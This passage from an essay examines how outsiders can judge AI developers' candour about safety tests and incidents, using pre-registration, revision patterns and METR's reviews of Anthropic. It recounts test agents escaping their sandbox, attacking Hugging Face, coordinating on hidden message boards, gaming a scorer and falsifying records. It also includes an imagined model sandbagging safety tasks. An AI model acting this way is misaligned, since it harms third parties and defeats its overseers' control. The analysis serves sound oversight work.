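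The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, much as the company in the cheap-talk model subtracts more once the public learns to add. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Scientists who declare their funding have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check their work, so the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. But anyone who hears a declaration has the same difficulty as the volunteers, because they learn that an adviser has a reason to lean one way but not how far the adviser leans.

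Disclosure can do very little for a system card, because everybody who reads one already knows that the developer wrote it.

### Declaring the question in advance

Medical researchers have a second remedy, which limits the sponsor's choices instead of disclosing them. Before a trial begins, they enter its main question in a public register. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and researchers record ten unrelated measures. If they can pick their main measure afterwards, the chance that they can report a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming the measure beforehand keeps the chance at 5%.

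In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when researchers had registered none of the trials in advance, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main measure. From 2000 on, when researchers had registered all of them in advance, only 2 of 25 did.

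Results on the other measures support the idea that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If they had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. Companies helped fund 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied drugs for them, but this did not produce a run of favourable results.

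The comparison is still only suggestive. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow them to infer a cause.

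A better comparison would be between registered and unregistered trials from the same years. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* makes this comparison for new cancer drugs. Registered trials were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, which its authors had not expected. One explanation they offer is that companies were quicker to register the trials they expected to go well. Researchers can also register a question and then change it. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a significant proportion of trials in the American register had their main measure changed after the trial began. A register constrains a sponsor only if somebody compares the published paper with the original entry.

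### Developers testing their own models

AI developers have most of the powers listed in the solvent maker's table. They design and run most of the safety tests of their own models, decide when to stop and choose which results go into the system card. Brundage and colleagues point out that when developers give outside assessors access to confidential information, they usually do so under private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

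*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations above the average. Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, not safety, but a developer could in the same way pick the safest-looking of 27 versions or the most flattering of 27 safety tests.

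Evidence on what system cards leave out is less direct. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and how people used their models after release. The 2025 index used some different questions and included new companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer's habits changed. The index also counts what companies failed to disclose, and cannot show whether they had hidden bad results.

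In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared the research topics of five leading AI companies and six universities. They found that the companies were increasingly studying how to test and align models before release, and giving less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This may partly reflect where the companies have the most expertise. Barnes and Bero asked whether researchers with industry funding reach more comforting conclusions about passive smoking, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety.

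There also seems to be no public register of AI safety tests. The nearest equivalent is a developer's safety framework, but a framework does not usually fix the full list of tests or the number of attempts, or commit the developer to publishing every result. The developer can also rewrite the framework.

The one good reason for developers not to publish their tests in advance is that a model could train on the questions. They could avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the test plan, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan. After the launch, the developer would show the plan to an outside reviewer, who could confirm that it was the original. A dishonest developer might register fifty plans and reveal only the best one, so the register would have to number every entry and require the developer to account for all of them.

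### When a developer publishes bad news

Developers can reply that only they can find many of these problems, and that they do publish embarrassing results. Anthropic, for example, admitted in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

An imagined case shows why access matters. Suppose a developer gives its newest model 100 pairs of equally hard coding tasks and tells it that one task in each pair will help make AI safer and the other will help make AI more capable. The model completes 30 of the capability tasks but only 20 of the safety tasks, and never mentions the difference.

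An outsider with ordinary access to the model could make the same comparison, given a reason to try. But only someone with the developer's access could check earlier versions to find out when in training the gap appeared. Taking safety tests away from developers altogether would therefore lose some such discoveries. Similarly, closing Haskell Laboratory would not have made Teflon safer. If developers used a model with such a gap to help build safety tests, the tests might also be worse without anyone having chosen that.

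Publishing the result would count in the developer's favour by the test of likelihood ratios, because a company that cared only about reassurance would be less likely to publish it. But the developer could publish this result and hold back others. In 1980 the medical director of 3M published the unwelcome finding that chemicals in this family had built up in the blood of the company's workers, and concluded that the workers had suffered no ill effects. A year later, 3M and DuPont kept the reports of birth defects confidential. If an AI developer published a dated list of every safety investigation it began, including those it dropped, outsiders could better judge whether the bad news it released was typical.

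## How accounts of an incident change over time

A company often has to describe an accident before it understands what happened, so its first account will have gaps and mistakes. Correcting them is not a sign of bad faith. But if every correction makes the accident look worse, the company may have written its earlier accounts to reassure people. Predictable revision is a pattern in which a speaker's later accounts keep moving in the same direction. A speaker who aims to be accurate should not show this pattern over many incidents.

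Suppose the solvent maker discovers that a tank has leaked. Its engineers think there is a 75% chance that 200 litres escaped and a 25% chance that 1,000 litres did. Next week they will dig up the ground and find out. Their best estimate today is the average of the two amounts, weighted by their probabilities:

0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 400 litres

After digging, the engineers will say either 200 or 1,000. They don't know which, but the weighted average of the two possible answers is again 400. The same is true of any estimate that makes full use of the speaker's evidence:

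Expected next estimate = present estimate

If the engineers expected their next estimate to be 500 litres, they would have a reason to say 500 today. A company that wanted to calm the town might announce a smaller amount.

| First statement | If 200 litres escaped (75%) | If 1,000 litres escaped (25%) | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 400 litres" | Falls by 200 | Rises by 600 | 0 |
| "200 litres" | No change | Rises by 800 | Up by 200 |

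The company that says "200 litres" will be exactly right three times out of four, so the statement is easy to defend. But whenever it revises the figure, it revises it upward. Over a dozen leaks, the town would notice that the company had never announced that a leak was smaller than it had thought.

The size of the changes to an account matters as well as how often it gets worse. The honest estimate in the table usually falls but occasionally rises a lot. Another honest estimate might rise slightly nine times in ten and drop sharply the tenth time.

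As with tobacco and oil, the best-known incidents are a poor sample. In a study of only the leaks that reached 1,000 litres, even the honest estimate of 400 litres would be too low every time.

### Confirmed so far

Early figures often grow for an innocent reason. After an earthquake, the number of confirmed deaths rises as rescuers search more buildings, which doesn't mean they were playing down the disaster. A company's figures will rise in the same way if it reports only what it has confirmed. Its staff may have forgotten to allow for what they had not yet examined, or its lawyers may have removed everything uncertain.

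The solvent maker can avoid this by giving a range: "We have confirmed that 200 litres escaped. The total could be as much as 1,000." If the digging then shows that 1,000 litres escaped, the town learns something new without the company having to retract anything. Outsiders can score ranges much as they score forecasts. If a company says it is 80% sure of each range, about four in five of the final figures should fall inside, and those that fall outside should not all be worse than the range.

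Calling a figure "preliminary" is less useful, because it warns people that the figure may change without telling them how far.

A company that wants to reassure people and one that merely forgets to account for what it hasn't examined can publish the same first account of an incident and the same corrections. Outsiders can tell them apart only by finding out what each company knew when it published the first account.

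### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack software. Agents that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet got online and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The public learned about this in stages over six weeks.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data and did not know which model the attacker had used. It advised users to replace their access tokens in the meantime. Its one poor guess was that the model must be either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, which overlooked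 the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable "pre-release" model, both running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

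Readers pictured a fairly small incident. Simon Willison, a programmer who followed the story closely, summarized the incident in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) as a model breaking out of its test environment to steal the answers. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* attributed the attack to two of OpenAI's most capable models. That was true, but many copies of one model can run at the same time, and OpenAI had not said how many copies had taken part.

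OpenAI added updates on 28 and 29 July. In one, it offered the reassurance that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. In another, it made the less reassuring disclosure that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's seven bullet points with a 23-page report from Hugging Face.

Two OpenAI employees gave a much fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a video of the talk. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal software service since May. They took control of the service in late June, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. SC Media (2026) listed this earlier, similar incident among the talk's main revelations. OpenAI believed it had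 fixed the problem afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that the public had waited "three long weeks" for an in-depth description, and noted that many viewers found it more unsettling than they had expected.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary. Two outside groups, METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. Willison thought OpenAI's report mostly repeated the Black Hat talk and that the biggest revelation came from the investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

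### What OpenAI knew on 21 July

The late-July updates contained good and bad news, and each of the two accounts that followed was worse than the one before. If an honest company's account were equally likely to get better or worse each time, it would get worse twice in a row one time in four. The two worse accounts alone are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI meant its first statement to reassure.

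The dates in OpenAI's technical report are much better evidence, because they show which facts the company discovered after 21 July and which it already knew but left out.

| Fact | When staff at OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were exchanging messages without permission | Late May | 5 August |
| A security alert had led staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August |
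| Agents had taken control of an internal software service | 5 July | 5 August |
| Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | 20 July | 5 August |

Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what happened. OpenAI said that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Whoever wrote the 21 July statement had about a day to do it, and may never have heard of the team that saw an agent using the board in late May.

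This excuse is weaker for the rest of the table. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff took the compromised service offline, and the next day they reported a flaw in it to its maker. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 20 July, the day before the public statement, they shut down 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. So the people responding to the incident knew agents had been communicating, and at least some of OpenAI's security staff knew this was the second break-in within three weeks.

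OpenAI had a good reason to withhold technical details, since other companies used the same software and some of its flaws were still unpatched. But it could have disclosed the earlier break-in without those details by adding one sentence: "Agents compromised the same service two weeks ago, and we restarted testing after we thought we had fixed it." Under Fischhoff's test for omissions, the statement should have included this sentence, because a customer deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents work unsupervised would think differently about a mishap that had happened twice.

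One sentence in OpenAI's account comes close to misleading readers with a true statement. After describing how the models got into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI caught its models during the attack. The alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. According to the technical report, the activity that set off the alert was directed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

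The reassuring update of 28 July also covered less than it seemed to. OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed that on 19 July an internal model from the same family as Astra, its next product, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own software service. OpenAI added that this model had been trained differently from Astra and was not intended for release. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the July update would not have guessed that a model from the same family as the next product had misbehaved too.

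OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role the day after it made the connection, but it would deserve more if it could have kept that role secret. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's software service in their records, so they would probably have identified OpenAI before long. A company that cared only about its image would therefore have disclosed its role too.

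OpenAI's disclosures of 26 August are stronger evidence of candour. Nobody outside the company could have discovered that a team noticed the agents' messages in late May, or that the staff on call decided on 27 June not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings, and OpenAI must have expected reporters to do so.

In the technical report it published that day, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The summary, which more people would read, therefore contains the franker admission, the reverse of what Supran and Oreskes found at ExxonMobil. But its timeline of sixteen events leaves out the alert of 27 June, perhaps the most embarrassing event.

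The summary also contains a reassurance about the future. OpenAI claimed that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence than if the system had caught an incident that nobody had already studied.

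### Five surprises

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, later listed five things she had got wrong before she began the investigation. She started a week before the Black Hat talk, so her mistakes roughly show what a well-informed reader would have taken from the first accounts.

| What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found | What OpenAI wrote on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
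| A few agents had escaped separately, or one had started several others | About 1,200 separate agents had found a way to communicate | Two models were involved, with no number of agents |
| Agents had now and then seen one another's files | They had sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week | Nothing about messages |
| They had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers | Most had wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer | They had wanted the solutions |
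| Each agent was working on its own task | Agents had often risked failing their own tasks to help the others | Nothing about co-operation |
| Agents had made no sophisticated attempt to cover up misbehaviour | About 7% of the records examined contained falsified actions, all apparently small trials | Nothing about the records |

Only the finding about the agents' motive contradicts something OpenAI had positively stated. The investigators' evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive. They had an AI system sort 100 agents by main motive, and it classified about 60 as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 as wanting solutions or other agents' work. They had no time to check the sorting carefully. In its summary, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, although it agreed that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they already had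 the answer. The July statement's overconfidence is a bigger problem than any error in it, because OpenAI wrote "all evidence suggests" two days after the alert of 19 July, when hardly anyone could have read the evidence.

OpenAI's account left a gap about the scale of the attack, which Cotra filled with a modest guess, as most people would. Hugging Face, the victim, had given a better clue than OpenAI on 16 July, when it described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" carrying out many thousands of actions, even though it could see only the receiving end of an attack launched from OpenAI's computers.

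It would be unfair to blame OpenAI's first statement for all five surprises. The investigators discovered the falsified records on their second-to-last day, in mid-August, and OpenAI may not have known about them in July. A list of surprises also leaves out the fears that the investigation did not confirm. For example, the investigators found that agents tampered with records to fool the automated scorer and only rarely thought about deceiving people, though they added that their searches might have missed stronger cases.

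### How the investigators' own account grew

The three outside investigators also kept producing worse news, and they had no obvious wish to reassure anyone. Their report describes how their understanding changed over time.

They arrived at OpenAI on 29 July for a planned two-day visit and began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI then gave them about 200 more, along with all the entries on the message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

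During a second visit in August, they measured how much of the agents' activity they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only 3 of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

If agents are about equally active, those figures put the full number between 950 and 1,425. The low end is 285 / 0.30, if the 285 transcripts cover 30% of the activity. The high end is 285 / 0.20, if they cover only 20%, as the 3 in 15 suggested. The investigators eventually counted about 1,200. A reader who had seen this range in mid-August would have found the final number alarming, but would have had no reason to think anyone had been hiding it.

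OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that the investigators' understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" once they had this fuller set. If they had published after the second visit, as they had offered to do, their report would have left out the falsified records.

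The published version is also incomplete, as the investigators acknowledged. OpenAI had limited their questions to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not examine how the behaviour began in May or what the agents did to OpenAI's systems later in July. OpenAI could also remove confidential material. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not accept payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

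Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the accident chose the investigators and what they saw. This complaint about the arrangement is serious, but the findings still don't look like reassurance, because the investigators needed the extra transcripts OpenAI supplied to report most of the alarming details in their final version.

### Judging the next incident

When a company describes an accident, an outsider should first check whether the victim, a journalist or a regulator had already disclosed it. If so, the company's admission is little evidence of candour. The admission is much stronger evidence if nobody else was likely to find out.

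How long a company took to disclose an accident is hard to judge because there are two delays. The time from the accident to its discovery shows how well the company monitors its models, and the time from discovery to disclosure shows how willing it is to tell the public. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended and announced it the next day. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken over its software service, but it took a month to tell the public.

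The Australian publication Information Age reported on another OpenAI incident, in which an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, and these dates do not show when OpenAI discovered it. If OpenAI found it at the end of August, its monitoring was slow but its disclosure was prompt. If it knew in June, it left the government uninformed for at least two months.

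The date of discovery also affects how we should read OpenAI's 28 July update on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote that its review to date had not identified any other activity as severe or as large. The breach in Australia had already happened by then. If OpenAI had not yet found it, "to date" was an honest warning that more might turn up. If OpenAI had found it, the sentence could still be literally true, because a breach of one portal may be less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have misled readers. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date its staff first noticed the breach. When a company reports an accident, outsiders need that date more than any other fact to judge its candour.

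An outsider should then look for what the company marked as unknown. Hugging Face named two specific gaps, and users could act on one by replacing their tokens. OpenAI called its whole statement "preliminary", so readers could not tell which parts were uncertain. The outside investigators did best because they estimated how much of the evidence they had not seen.

It also matters whether the company volunteers its corrections and makes them easy to find. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a dated correction is healthy because it preserves what an organisation knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently. OpenAI met this standard in July, when it put its updates above the original text and left the words "pre-release model" in place, so anyone can see what changed. It did less well in August, when its summary gave a fuller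 account without pointing out where this differed from the first one. Readers had to compare the two accounts to notice that "discovered internally" had become an alert about something else.

Companies also find incidents late because nobody had looked for them. Anthropic discovered some incidents involving its own models only while it was assembling material for METR. Reporting such incidents counts in a company's favour, but it also means that the company's previous count was too low and that its ordinary monitoring had missed something a search of its records could find. Outsiders should be careful not to punish a company for searching. If a developer reports 4 incidents one year and 15 the next, its models may be behaving worse, or its staff may have checked more of the logs. The developer can help people tell the difference by publishing how many hours of agents' work it examined each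 year. If it found 4 incidents in 1,000 hours and then 15 in 10,000, the rate fell from 4 per 1,000 hours to 1.5, even though the total nearly quadrupled.

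## Outside review: access, independence and the right to publish

A developer can publish how many hours of its agents' work it examined, but outsiders cannot open the logs to check the number. They have to rely on somebody who has seen them. The solvent maker might likewise announce that an independent laboratory had confirmed the town's water was safe. Before trusting this, a resident would want to know five things:

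- Who chose the laboratory?
- Who pays it, and would it lose work by bringing bad news?
- Did it take its own samples from all fourteen wells, or read the company's figures for nine?
- Can the company cut its report or block it?
- Did it only check the company's argument, or did it make its own estimate of the danger?

People tend to overlook the last question. A laboratory that only checks the company's argument may find mistakes in it but never hear about a leaking tank that the argument left out.

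### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They left about half of 473 factories under the old system. For the other half, they made three changes:

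1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.
3. Other engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. Researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

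A passing report was therefore almost worthless. Auditors passed 93% of factories, but only 41% were within the limit. Even if auditors passed every factory within the limit, those factories made up only 41/93, or 44%, of the ones that passed. For a regulator who already knew the overall rate, a pass raised the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. If the same reduction held for particulates, a passing report would have raised the chance that a factory was clean from 41% to about 80%. The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

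Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. The old system had therefore given ordinary firms a reason to lie, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and back-checks together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Engineers also agree on how to measure chimney emissions, an advantage that AI reviewers lack.

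### Agreement on "very low"

Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them make up the longest public record of outside review in AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from the models then in use was "very low, but not fully negligible". The main reasons it gave for the low risk were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

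For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and some of the underlying data. It also interviewed staff and had Anthropic confirm a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. METR agreed with the report's conclusion. Its main doubt was that Opus 4 might do some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but it thought this unlikely to create much danger.

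Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, and METR's list of problems shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. The revisions made the published report more accurate, but readers couldn't see how accurate it had been before METR's review. A reader trying to judge a company's aim would learn more from the first draft, as the EPA's inspector general did.

METR also used two labels for the risk when it agreed with Anthropic, "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in its later discussion, apparently without meaning any difference. Ten months later, Anthropic changed its own label from one to the other.

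### Agreement with weak parts

By March 2026, METR had a better way to handle revisions. Anthropic wrote a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and revised it after METR commented. METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, and recommended that readers use the first review because it covered the report as METR originally received it.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It worried that the model had recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also said its confidence came partly from the fact that customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

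That admission limits how much reassurance the review offers about the next model. Nobody has weeks of public use to draw on when a developer decides whether to release a model or first lets its own staff use it. If Anthropic had asked METR for a verdict before the launch, METR would have had to rely more on the claims it considered weak.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February. It judged that the section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it poor, so readers should look for a judgement on each.

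### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the label for catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did this because it was uncertain, not because it had new evidence. The company added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

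This sounds contradictory, but a careful forecaster can hold both views. Suppose a developer's argument, if it is sound, implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the danger is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. With these invented figures, a developer whose doubts about its argument grew from 5% to 10% should nearly double its estimate, even if nothing had happened to the models. METR's complaints about weak supporting claims matter for the same reason. Anthropic published no figures like these, so readers can't tell how much doubt it added.

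Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft report. The Next Web reports that the company gave the model access to internal documents, code and staff Slack messages, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what Anthropic knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Few human reviewers could read so much so quickly, but Anthropic had built this reviewer, and Mythos 5 was one of the main models whose safety the report assessed.

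METR published its review of the same risk assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

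METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk of misalignment three times between October 2025 and October 2026, but the verdicts alone don't show that the reason for the third agreement was much less comforting. It relied on the models' limited abilities, which stop protecting people as soon as the models improve, whereas good safeguards can protect people from more capable models too.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

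Two weeks later, METR published evidence about that speed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR made its own estimate instead of checking the company's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI.

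METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the basis for this. Anthropic tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR found that scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

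The public evidence alone is therefore consistent with a much smaller acceleration. METR's confidence in "about twice" came partly from evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish. METR listed the kinds of material it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Readers would need those details most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

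The finding does not clearly hurt Anthropic, since it may impress investors and supports Amodei's argument for new laws. Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR. Readers therefore have reason to check this finding too, but the redactions make that hard.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

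In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

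Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left readers more certain than the company was. It fails Fischhoff's test for omissions, because the missing doubt would have mattered to someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic was close to a danger level. The gap between the private and public versions is small, though, and far narrower than the one between the cigarette companies' files and their advertisements. Anthropic also gave the private version to a reviewer who was likely to notice the difference, which a company determined to hide it would have avoided.

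METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, went further, saying that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help.

The two reviews of the August report also came out long after 15 July, the date they covered. The second appeared sixteen weeks later. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would once have made in thirty-two, so a verdict that depends on models being weak can be out of date by the time it is published.

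### What a redaction statement can tell readers

METR usually begins a review by stating what the company removed. A reader who knows how to interpret these short statements can learn a lot about how far to trust the rest of the review.

| Document | What METR wrote about redactions | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | They "strike a reasonable balance" | Somebody who saw the missing passages thought that publishing them would add little |
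| Pilot study of four companies, February to March 2026 | With noted exceptions, no other redacted information "was important to our conclusions" | The published evidence should be enough to test most of the conclusions |
| Review of the August report, 20 October | "No redactions were made to our review" | Anthropic cut nothing from METR's text, but METR had read things the public had not |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, 5 November | Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" | Nobody outside can fully check the main conclusion |
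| Review of the section on automated R&D, 5 November | METR described every redaction "important to our conclusions" | Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but not what it shows |

The first statement was useful because METR named the only missing facts that mattered to its judgement, which were an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. Anthropic had also marked each cut in its report, so readers could see that it had removed nothing else. The second row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

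Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the public saw a redacted version. Some examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version therefore gave readers a more flattering picture, even though Anthropic had not changed the review.

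Anthropic also had the right to veto that review. It did not use the veto, even though the review contained harsh criticism, which counts in its favour. But when a company has a veto, readers can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews, just as they couldn't tell how many liver studies the solvent maker had left unpublished.

For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not have inferred anything from METR's silence about redactions, because a heavily cut report could have looked the same as an uncut one. The right to disclose at least let readers see that they were being asked to trust METR's judgement.

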